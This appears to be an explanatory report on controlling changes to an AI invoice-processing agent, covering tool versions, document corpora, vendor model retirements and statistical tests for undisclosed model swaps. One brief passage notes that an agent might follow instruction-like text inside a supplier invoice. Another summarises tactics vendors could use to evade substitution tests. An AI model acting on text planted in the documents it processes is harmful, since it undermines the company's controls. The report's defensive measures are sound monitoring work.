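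This kind of approval can slow even trivial edits. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reported that a small change to a description did not appear in ChatGPT after publication, and learned that it needed a new version and a new review. An accounting department would probably accept this process, since it already requires a ticket to change one number.

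A tool's behaviour can change even when its description is frozen. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI's public app directory locks the description after submission, but calls go to the developer's live server. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a request to GitHub's MCP server to create a repository (a store for code) that specifies only the name. Version 1.3.0 makes the repository public, and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The tool's definition also changed between those versions, but the paper also reports other releases that handled a call differently even though their definitions matched.

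The accounting equivalent might be a change to the default posting date. Suppose the posting tool uses the invoice date when the agent gives no date, and the vendor changes that default to the date of posting. An invoice dated 29 December that the agent processes on 3 January would then go into the wrong financial year. The error would affect the figures that the auditor examines most closely, and the tool's description might not mention dates.

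Even a recorded version number may not identify the software completely. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers had to reinstall four servers between two rounds of tests. They used the version numbers they had recorded, but three tools then behaved differently, probably because the servers relied on other software whose versions nobody had fixed.

The company can therefore store the whole installed program, including its dependencies, for a tool it runs itself. If the tool runs on someone else's computers, the company can store only the definition and has to test the behaviour from outside. It can also make the harness specify every input that matters, including the posting date. In the GitHub example, a request that specified a private repository got one from both versions.

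### When is a document a change?

The retrieval corpus is harder to classify, because most companies add documents to it without thinking of them as software. Requiring a ticket and a test for every new contract would soon make the change procedure unworkable, but exempting all documents would let a finance manager alter the agent's behaviour by uploading a memo.

One workable test is whether the text could change how the agent handles other transactions. If it could, the company should treat the text as a change, even if it is worded as a plain statement of fact. The company can treat text that only states facts about the current transaction as data.

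A supplier's invoice is data. It gives an amount, a date and an order number, which the agent uses once. If it also contains the sentence "Our prices rose by 3% in May", the agent should treat this as the supplier's claim and check it against the contract or refer the invoice to a clerk. The claim should not affect how the agent handles the next invoice.

Suppose the finance director revises the payment policy so that staff may accept freight charges of up to $50 that do not appear on the purchase order. By the test, this is a change, just as it would clearly be if someone had put the same sentence in the system prompt. The policy has probably been approved already, but the approvers were deciding whether the rule was right for the business, not whether the agent would apply it correctly. Clerks would have learned of the new rule gradually and might have asked what to do about a charge of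 $50.01, whereas the agent may start to apply it on the first invoice after the upload. Uploading the policy therefore releases the change, so the company should first test the agent on a few invoices with freight charges.

A saved memory is the least obvious case. After processing an invoice, the agent might write the note "This supplier always bills freight separately". The note states a fact rather than an instruction, but it could lead the agent to accept every later freight charge from that supplier. If the supplier sends 40 invoices a month with $60 of freight on each, the agent would post $2,400 a month that no purchase order supports. The note counts as a change under the test, although nobody requested it and it may rest on a single invoice. The harness could hold each new note until a clerk approves it, or the company could turn memory off and put the few notes worth keeping into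 the system prompt.

Price lists and ordinary contract terms fall in between. A new price affects many invoices, but in a way the company can predict, so it seems enough for someone in purchasing to approve it and for the company to keep the old version. A contract needs more attention when it contains an unusual clause, such as one that allows seasonal surcharges. If the company signs or amends 30 contracts a month and three have such clauses, someone would still have to read all 30, but the company would only have to test three.

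The company should treat the search software as part of the corpus too. *ProbeID* reports that a server for looking up software documentation ranked its results differently from one call to the next. An invoice agent with such a tool might find a supplier's 2025 contract on Monday and its 2026 contract on Tuesday, although neither document had changed. Removing contracts that are no longer in force would prevent this particular error.

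Staff can use the test to decide which documents to send for approval, but the model receives everything as text and may not distinguish those documents from the rest. This matters most for text from outside the company. The model might act on a sentence in an invoice that reads like an instruction, even if the supplier meant no harm. Nobody can approve 10,000 invoices a month in advance, so the company has to restrict what the agent can do after reading one. If the posting tool itself rejects any invoice without an open purchase order, no wording on the invoice can get it posted without one.

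## How do vendors update and retire models, and can a customer hold one still?

The model is the part of the invoice agent that the company controls least. The vendor decides when to release a replacement, when to stop running the old model, and what to do with requests that still ask for the old one. Anthropic retires models to have capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. In a 2026 email announcing the shutdown of nearly 30 models, OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. A customer copied the email into the forum thread *Deprecation notice*.

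A replacement model can be better overall but worse at one customer's task. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that "it's impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially when a customer has tuned its prompt to the old model's quirks. The invoice agent's rule about Portuguese dates is an example of such tuning. Each retirement is therefore a change the company has to test on the vendor's schedule.

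### What the vendors promise

OpenAI and Anthropic promise a minimum period of notice. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, promises a minimum life for each version instead. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed the earliest date on which each model might shut down.

| Vendor | Promise for generally available models | What happens to later requests |
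|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | They fail |
| Microsoft Azure | At least 12 months, then 6 more for existing customers | They fail, unless Azure has already upgraded the customer |
| Google (Gemini API) | An earliest shutdown date for each model | Some fail, others go to a newer model |

OpenAI promises less notice for some models. It gives at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding, and may give only two weeks for previews. It can also shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

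With six months' notice, the invoice company knows by the end of June that its model will last until 31 December, but with 60 days' notice it doesn't know until 1 November. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing a date before which it will not retire each current model. That date is apparently a year after release, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it is 22 September 2027.

Retirement dates also depend on who sells the model. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Azure's standard service dropped the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, and the date for several other Azure services is 1 October 2026. OpenAI will keep selling the same snapshot until January 2027. Products built on a model can drop it even sooner. On 7 May 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant 25 days to stop using GPT-4.1, which remained available from OpenAI.

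Anthropic's dates likewise apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude models on Bedrock, its service for hosted models, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to look up the date themselves. Someone at the invoice company should be responsible for checking it. For OpenAI's models, the check is fairly easy to automate, because a program can request the list of models and read any shutdown date. A daily check could open a ticket when a date appears.

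### What notice customers have received

Anthropic has given at least the notice it promised in all 11 retirement announcements since September 2024. The notice ranged from 60 to 189 days, but it was only 60 to 62 days in the six announcements since December 2025, so a customer should plan for 60 days.

OpenAI has usually kept to six months as well. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. But on 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. Under its policy, customers would have kept these models until April, because they are general-purpose models and the three-month minimum is for specialised variants.

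OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the shorter notice. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out within a week that the six-month promise was on the same page as the announcement, and that OpenAI gave no reason there. The safety exception might apply, but OpenAI didn't invoke it. A customer's 30 October post on OpenAI's developer forum about the shutdown "without required notice" had no replies in mid-November.

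The announcements can also be wrong or unclear. The 2026 email listed a model for searching documents, text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI then said it was not retiring. A speech model disappeared from the published list and later returned. The email also named `gpt-4-turbo`, an alias, without the snapshot behind it, so customers had to guess whether the snapshot would be retired too. In *Clarification needed*, another customer asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its snapshot shut down. OpenAI's current page lists both names for that model. For GPT-4o it lists only the snapshots, and Digital Matters advised readers to assume the aliases would stop working too.

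### When an old name leads to a new model

When Anthropic retires a model, API requests for it return an error. The invoice agent would stop working, and nobody could overlook that. The outage would be expensive, because clerks would have to process about 330 more invoices a day until the company fixed the problem.

Google has often sent such requests to a newer model instead. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, a generally available model released eight weeks earlier, and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning.

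On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to the copy of Google's notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, it deprecated two of them, including 2.5 Pro, on 2 November, and 29 days later, on 1 December, it began to route requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of these requests fail because the new model doesn't accept some of the old settings, and others get an answer from 3.8 Flash instead of 2.5 Pro.

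Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent reroute is worse for customers than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces errors on the first day. This is debatable for a chat service, whose users may prefer a slightly different answer to no answer, but it seems right for the invoice agent. If the agent's requests fail, the invoices wait for a clerk, but if the requests are rerouted, the agent keeps posting invoices using a model that nobody at the company has tested.

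When a vendor announces that it will reroute a model's requests to another model, the company can make those requests fail instead. Its harness could store an expiry date for each approved model, set to the day before the vendor's date, and send every invoice to a clerk from then on. This wouldn't have helped with Gemini 3.7 Flash, because there was no date to enter.

A date in a model's name doesn't always prevent a redirect either. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a newer preview and announced that the old name would automatically point to the new version. A reviewer at a customer company would have seen "03-25" in the settings before and after the switch, and might reasonably have taken it for a snapshot. A preview is a poor choice for accounting anyway, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was not a preview.

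Customers who use an alias such as OpenAI's `chat-latest` at least know that the model will change. The alias points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI switched it to a new model on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Each time, OpenAI recommended other models for production use. If the invoice agent had called `chat-latest` since June, four different models would have posted invoices by year-end, and the auditor would have needed evidence about each.

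On Azure, a model can change because of a setting the customer chose and forgot. Each deployment (one customer's installation of a model) has an upgrade policy, and one option is to stay on the current version. Azure began automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March 2026, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, which tracks such announcements. That was 22 days before the retirement date, so a company that had planned its tests for late March could have been too late. The upgrade policy should be a configuration item, meaning a component the company records and places under change management. Staying on a version only delays the problem, because requests fail once Azure retires it.

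Vendors also repair models without renaming them. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It announced the fix and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations, but it didn't change the models' names. An agent that was tested with either model on 23 September would have read suppliers' scanned invoices differently after the fix.

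### A model that retires three weeks after year-end

Suppose the invoice agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model 60 days later, on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed that retirement date on 4 December. The company has to replace the model just before or just after the audit date of 31 December.

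If the company switches at the close of business on 10 December, it has had 17 days, including Thanksgiving, to test and approve the new model. The model will then run for 21 days before year-end and process roughly 6,800 invoices, which is enough for an auditor to test. About 135 of them should have an unlisted freight charge, which the agent is supposed to refer to a clerk. But that leaves little time to correct a problem. If a clerk discovers on 20 December that the new model posts most of those 135 invoices instead of referring them, the company has 11 days to change the prompt, test it again and run it long enough for the auditor to examine. If it can't, the control may be ineffective at year-end, the one date that the auditor's opinion covers.

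The company could instead keep Opus 4.5 until 31 December and switch in the first three weeks of January. The opinion on internal control would then cover a model that had run for months. But accounts payable would change its main tool while closing the books, when invoices for December's goods are still arriving and must be recorded in the right year. The auditor would also have to finish any tests that need the old model by 22 January. After that, the auditor could still examine saved results, but couldn't test how Opus 4.5 handled a credit note if nobody had tried one.

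I expect most companies would do better to run both models for a while. The harness sends each invoice to both and records what the new model would have done. It must give the posting tool only to the old model, or the company will enter invoices twice. If their results differ on 2% of invoices, clerks will have about 136 cases to review from the three weeks before year-end, and the company can switch in early January with good evidence about the new model.

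None of this helps if the new model fails its tests, because Opus 4.5 still becomes unavailable on 22 January. The company would then need five full-time clerks to process its 10,000 invoices a month, which would take about 830 hours at five minutes each. It could instead buy Opus 4.5 through Amazon Bedrock or Google, if their retirement dates are later. A snapshot is supposed to be identical on every platform, but the move would require new credentials and another test.

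Customers of other vendors have less choice about whether their model changes in December. A company still using GPT-5 must switch by 11 December, although it has known this since June. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 and will redirect requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. It announced this on 1 December, so a company using Argon would have two weeks to test Carbon before the switch and would then use it for the last 17 days of the year.

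The problem will probably recur in 2027. Anthropic doesn't promise to keep any of its listed Claude models until 31 December 2027. The latest date it promises is 9 November, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Models can stay available past these dates, as Claude Haiku 4.5 has since October 2026, but a company can't count on it. A company could instead schedule its own switch. If it moves every April to a model released in March, and Anthropic continues to promise a year, the model should last through the year-end and most of the audit.

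### Vendors also retire the tools for controlling changes

OpenAI has also withdrawn the tools it gave customers to manage their prompts and tests. Developers could store a prompt on its platform and call it from their programs until 30 November 2026. OpenAI now tells them to put the prompt in their own code. This is probably an improvement for the invoice company, because the prompt then goes through the same approvals as the rest of the program.

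Losing the evaluation dashboard is more awkward because customers used it for regression tests, running a fixed set of cases before and after a change to see what got worse. OpenAI made the dashboard read-only, set 30 November as its shutdown date and recommended another testing tool, Promptfoo. A company moving off GPT-4o thus lost its means of comparing the old and new models at least 45 days before the old model's shutdown, unless it had already set up a replacement.

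The old results may also be audit evidence. If the company ran a baseline test on the dashboard, the auditor may want to see it well into 2027, after the shutdown date, so the company had to export the test invoices, the expected and actual answers, the date and the exact model name by 30 November.

Customers who trained their own version of an OpenAI model lose it when the original model shuts down, and OpenAI will accept no new training jobs through its self-service platform after 6 January 2027. If the company had trained GPT-4o mini on its own past invoices, it would lose that version on 14 January and could not train a newer OpenAI model in the same way.

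### Ways to hold a model still

The easiest method is to call a snapshot by its full identifier, which costs nothing. This stops the vendor from moving the company to a newer model through an alias, but only until the vendor retires the snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted about 14 months, from its snapshot date in September 2025 to 30 November 2026, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months. That is usually long enough to cover one year-end but not two. GPT-6 Luna, like Anthropic's newer models, has no date in its name, so the company has to look up what the vendor promises.

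Dedicated capacity, where the vendor reserves computers for one customer, can extend a model's life. OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to arrange it through its sales team after the shutdown date. This may suit a bank with thousands of employees using one model. On Azure, customers with reserved capacity kept GPT-4o six months longer than those on the standard service, but so did customers of some shared services. Even with dedicated capacity, the vendor still runs the computers and the serving software.

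A contract could give the company a firmer commitment than a documentation page, which OpenAI departed from in October without saying why. Google Cloud's terms of service already do this in part. According to *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*, they set a minimum period between deprecation and shutdown, but only for the services they list, so Google Cloud can offer different terms for similar models. It also extended the life of one image model by more than five months, to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

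The invoice company would want its contract to require the vendor to give six months' notice before retiring a model, retire nothing between 1 December and the end of the audit, and return an error for a retired model instead of substituting another. The vendor should also give notice of changes to the serving software that might affect answers. If the vendor broke these terms, it would owe the company compensation at most, which wouldn't restore the model, but the auditor could compare the vendor's conduct with a definite obligation.

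A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of this. Suppose each invoice requires 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. At OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the company would pay about $500 a month, or about $25 with GPT-6 Luna. A vendor has little reason to rewrite its terms for that amount, so the company may do better to buy through a large cloud contract it already has.

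A company can hold a model still indefinitely only by downloading one whose files are public and running it on computers the company controls. No vendor can then retire the model or point its name to a different one. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, but this matters less to a company that wants to hold a model still, because it has already accepted that the model will fall behind. Companies that still used GPT-4o in the autumn of 2026, for example, were content with a model from 2024.

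Cost is a more serious objection. If a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, running it all month costs about $14,600, compared with $500 for the hosted model. But invoices can wait until the evening, and running the server for two hours a night would cost about $1,200. The company would probably spend more on the people who maintain the system than on the server. They would have to keep the model and the serving software at fixed versions, restrict access to both, and install security patches, each of which is a change that needs a ticket and a test.

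A company without such staff could pay a hosting firm to run the open-weight model. The host might change its serving software or drop the model, just as OpenAI or Anthropic might. But the company could keep its own copy of the model's files and move them to another host, which it can't do with Claude Opus 4.5.

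## How can a customer learn of a change the vendor did not announce?

A company that stays on a hosted model has two ways to learn of an unannounced update. It can send the model the same questions at different times and compare the answers, or rely on an independent auditor's report about the vendor. Asking the vendor may not work, because the vendor may not have noticed the change either.

### Three faults at Anthropic

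In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates and, for the first fault, the share of requests affected.

The first fault began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took until 16 September to reach all of its own platforms and Google Cloud.

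The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The third fault came from new code for choosing the next word. This code exposed an older bug that sometimes excluded the most likely word. Anthropic withdrew the new code from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September.

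Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation and didn't begin to investigate until late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic told customers on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic had checked its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to small groups first. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its live systems, but in 2026 it again took weeks to trace the faults in Claude Code.

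If the invoice agent had run on Sonnet 4 at the time, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have sent about 80 of its invoices a month to the wrong servers, though many would probably still have been processed correctly. The number would also have depended on the company's choice of platform. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, although all three platforms offered the same model.

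### Comparing two sets of answers

To detect an unannounced change, a customer has to check whether a model's old and new answers differ from each other more than the answers within each set do. Asking one question twice isn't enough, because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

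Suppose the company gives its agent the same test invoice, with an unlisted freight charge, ten times in October and ten times in November. In October the agent refers it to a clerk nine times and posts it once. In November it refers it six times and posts it four times. The company can compare the two months in four steps:

1. It takes every pair of October answers and works out the share that agree. This is 36 of 45 pairs, or 0.80.
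2. It does the same for November, where 21 of 45 pairs agree, or 0.47.
3. It pairs each October answer with each November answer. Here 58 of 100 pairs agree, or 0.58.
4. It adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third: 0.80 + 0.47 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.11.

The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of answers. It is close to zero when an October answer and a November answer agree about as often as two answers from the same month.

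To judge whether 0.11 is large, the company can use a permutation test. It pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this a thousand times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one. In this example, this happens about 30% of the time, so the company has no good evidence of a change, even though the agent posted the invoice four times as often in November. With 100 answers a month in the same proportions, it would happen in fewer than one in 10,000 random splits.

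Detecting a smaller change takes more answers. If the agent's rate of correct referrals fell from 95% to 90%, the company would need roughly 430 answers from each month to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this statistic to longer text. Two long answers are rarely identical, so they counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same character or token. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages, and collected an average of ten answers to each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money.

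In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company offers a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the model files Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1.

The invoice company has no published files to compare with because its vendor keeps the model's weights private. It can instead compare the model's current answers with earlier ones, but it has to collect the earlier answers before anything changes, ideally on the day it approves the model.

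Daily testing also produces false alarms, about 18 a year at a false alarm rate of 5%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that accumulates evidence across tests and declares a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each test uses 800 very short requests. In trials on the researchers' own server, the system detected a new model, new serving software or quantization at the next hourly test. It took 18 tests to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that governs how randomly the model picks words.

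The researchers' monitoring of commercial services produced one confirmed case. In December 2025, the hosting firm Parasail told them that an alarm coincided with its move to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm at nearly every test of one model in November, while the service run by the model's creator, Moonshot, triggered none. A customer of DeepInfra would have learned little from any single alarm, but could have concluded that a different host would be easier to audit.

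### Cheaper tests

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These logarithms contain much more information than the answer, because a probability can fall from 60% to 55% without changing which token the model usually picks.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used this to make monitoring very cheap. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they repeat the request and average the value for each token. If a₁ to aₙ are the old averages for n tokens, and b₁ to bₙ the new ones, the test statistic is the average gap:

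S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. In trials on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one. Two didn't reply, and two would not share details. The method works only where the vendor returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned them.

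*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) avoids that limit by using prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts its first token varies between the two. A slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing. The customer needs only five such prompts, asked three times each. The researchers found at least one for 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. In a separate trial, set up earlier, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting firm Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

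| Method | What the customer needs | Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers | Several hundred answers, and a reference to compare them with | About $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published model |
| Log probabilities | A vendor that returns them | About $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints |
| Tied prompts | Prompts found in advance for each model | About $2.20 | 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints |

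OpenAI's older API also returns a code with each answer, called `system_fingerprint`, that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. The code changes far too often for an accounting department to use it to detect model changes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, always with the same prompt and settings. The dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes, and the snapshot with the fewest returned 37. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

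Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a dated name doesn't identify a fixed configuration. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the answers were changing too. The log-probability study found no changes at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints in the second half of 2025. The two studies cover different periods, so the comparison is loose, but much of the rotation in these codes may have no noticeable effect on answers.

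Pinning a model's identifier doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a pinned model whose answers drifted. One of the study's measures halved while a related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the drift.

### Catching a swapped model

Several newer tests look only for the replacement of one model by another. Researchers designed them for customers who buy through resellers, who can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one.

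In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) detect model substitutions by asking about facts so obscure that a model barely knows them. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even when it is wrong, and other models tend not to make the same mistakes. Their test caught all 155 of the substitutions they considered economically relevant and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at real resellers. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

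Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, instead ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models pick some options more often than others. They used five questions and 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

The invoice company could use either test to catch the kind of redirect Google announced for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it had recorded the old model's answers beforehand. But a test that tolerates harmless differences in serving will also miss some differences that matter. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different model 78% of the time but a slight change in temperature only 8% of the time. It was designed this way to avoid accusing honest resellers. More sensitive tests can raise false alarms. Providers usually don't document the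 temperatures, default prompts and serving software they choose, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparison with a single reference can mistake these choices for a substituted model.

Rare faults are hard to detect with any of these methods. In simulations, Fang and colleagues could detect a substitute 95% of the time when it answered at least 15% of requests. The first Anthropic fault reached that level only around its worst hour. At the fault's original rate of 0.8%, about two requests in a test of 250 would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to distinguish from noise. The customer would have had a better chance of finding such a fault by checking the invoices its agent had posted.

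A dishonest vendor could also evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists tactics for doing this, including recognising test questions and mixing answers from two models. This probably matters less to a company buying directly from a large vendor, where a change is more likely to be an honest mistake. Even so, a vendor would find it harder to single out test questions that look like ordinary invoices.

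### Does the difference matter to invoices?

An alarm from one of these tests is a reason to investigate, but on its own it isn't evidence that the agent has become worse. The model may have begun to write "matches order 4471" instead of "order 4471 matched", a change that doesn't matter to an accountant. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of distance with accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

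The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is more dangerous. A model may respond to the letter "x" exactly as before and still have become worse at reading credit notes. Further training tends to alter a model's answers to everything, so the letter "x" is a sensitive test of changes to the weights. But it is a poor test for faults that appear only with long inputs, and each invoice request contains about 20,000 tokens of contracts, orders and instructions.

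So the company also needs to test the agent on invoices, and the test should compare the agent's actions rather than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) compares actions by counting two results as the same only when they come from the same test template and the agent chose the same option. For the invoice agent, the options might be to post the invoice, refer it to a clerk, or look up another document.

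It should also report results separately for each kind of invoice. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, across three announced upgrades. Even when an upgrade raised the overall score, by as much as 7.3 percentage points, up to 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse answers. An agent could likewise improve on ordinary invoices but get worse on those with freight charges, and its average score would not show the decline.

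An invoice test costs more than the short ones. At about 5 cents an invoice on GPT-6.1 Sol, running 50 test invoices ten times each costs $25. Doing this every day would cost about $750 a month, more than the $500 the company pays for the agent's actual work. It would be more sensible to run one of the cheap tests every day, and the invoice test once a week and immediately after any alarm. That would cost a little over $100 a month. The weekly run is meant to catch changes that the cheap test can't detect.

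The company should first read its contract, which may restrict testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that six of nine model providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on competing uses. Cohere, one of the nine, prohibits accessing its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", which could be read to cover a regression test. A vendor would be unlikely to object to a company testing its own agent on its own invoices, since the company isn't competing with anyone, but a sentence in the contract permitting such tests would settle the question.

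Customers wouldn't have to infer so much from answers if vendors could prove which model had produced them. None of the nine providers publishes a way for outsiders to verify this. It is technically possible for at least some models. The hosting firm Replicate, for example, labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check whether they are still using the version they tested. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger arrangement, in which protected hardware signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration. They add that the infrastructure needed to manage the keys doesn't yet exist for AI systems, and that the vendor would have to take part.

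### What a report about the vendor covers

The other route is a service auditor's report, which spares a supplier from admitting an auditor from every customer.

In the United States, such reports are called SOC reports. A SOC 1 report covers a supplier's controls that are relevant to its customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Either can be Type 1, which describes the controls and assesses their design at one date, or Type 2, which also tests whether they worked over a period. The invoice company needs a Type 2 report because only that type includes the tests required by AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard.

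OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered customers SOC 2 Type 2 reports. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also issue SOC 1 reports on their cloud services, which may make it easier for a listed company to buy a model through a cloud platform. Suppliers normally release the full reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so the company has to ask for the report and check that it covers the service the agent uses.

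Under paragraph .B21 of the standard, the auditor should check the period covered, the applications and controls tested, how those controls relate to the company's own, and the results. The second and third points are likely to cause the most difficulty. A typical SOC 2 report would show whether the vendor removes former employees' access and approves changes to its software. None of its five categories covers whether a model handles the same invoice the same way in November as in March. The closest, processing integrity, concerns whether processing is complete, valid and accurate, but a vendor could meet it by showing that every request receives an answer from the model the customer named.

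A service auditor's report on change controls can miss faults like those of 2025. If an auditor had sampled Anthropic's changes from that August, including the new traffic arrangement of 29 August, they might well have found that engineers had approved, tested and gradually released each one. The report could then have correctly concluded that Anthropic's change controls worked that month, even though up to 16% of requests for one model went to the wrong servers.

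Such a report is still useful as evidence that strangers can't alter the model and that the vendor records its own changes, neither of which a customer can test from outside. It supports the claim that nobody changed the model without permission, but provides little information about the effect of the changes the vendor permitted.

### What the report leaves to the customer

SOC reports usually list controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate. If the report states that the supplier's controls meet their aims only when customers operate these controls, paragraph .B22 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the company is doing so. A model vendor's list might include protecting API keys, choosing a fixed snapshot, and reviewing the model's output before relying on it.

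The last item would be difficult for the invoice company, whose agent posts invoices under $5,000 so that nobody has to review them. If the company filed the report away without reading this list, it could be relying on the vendor for a control that the vendor had explicitly left to the company.

Suppose the report covers the year to 30 September. The agent will process about 30,000 more invoices before 31 December, and the auditor must ask management about changes at the vendor since the report. Under paragraph .B24, these include changes in the data the company receives from the vendor. A company that has tested the model daily can answer with dated test results.

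The auditor must also consider whether other audit work suggests that something changed. If the daily test raised an alarm on 12 November and the invoice test then showed more freight charges posted, the vendor's clean report for the period to 30 September would not be enough. Under paragraph .B26, the auditor could contact the vendor through the company, visit it, or ask that a service auditor do extra tests. These requests are unlikely to succeed for a customer paying $500 a month. But the same paragraph lets the auditor evaluate procedures that management performed. The company could have clerks rematch a sample of November's invoices by hand, which would show how the agent had performed on real invoices even if the vendor never explained what had changed.

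## What does approving a change establish when outputs vary?

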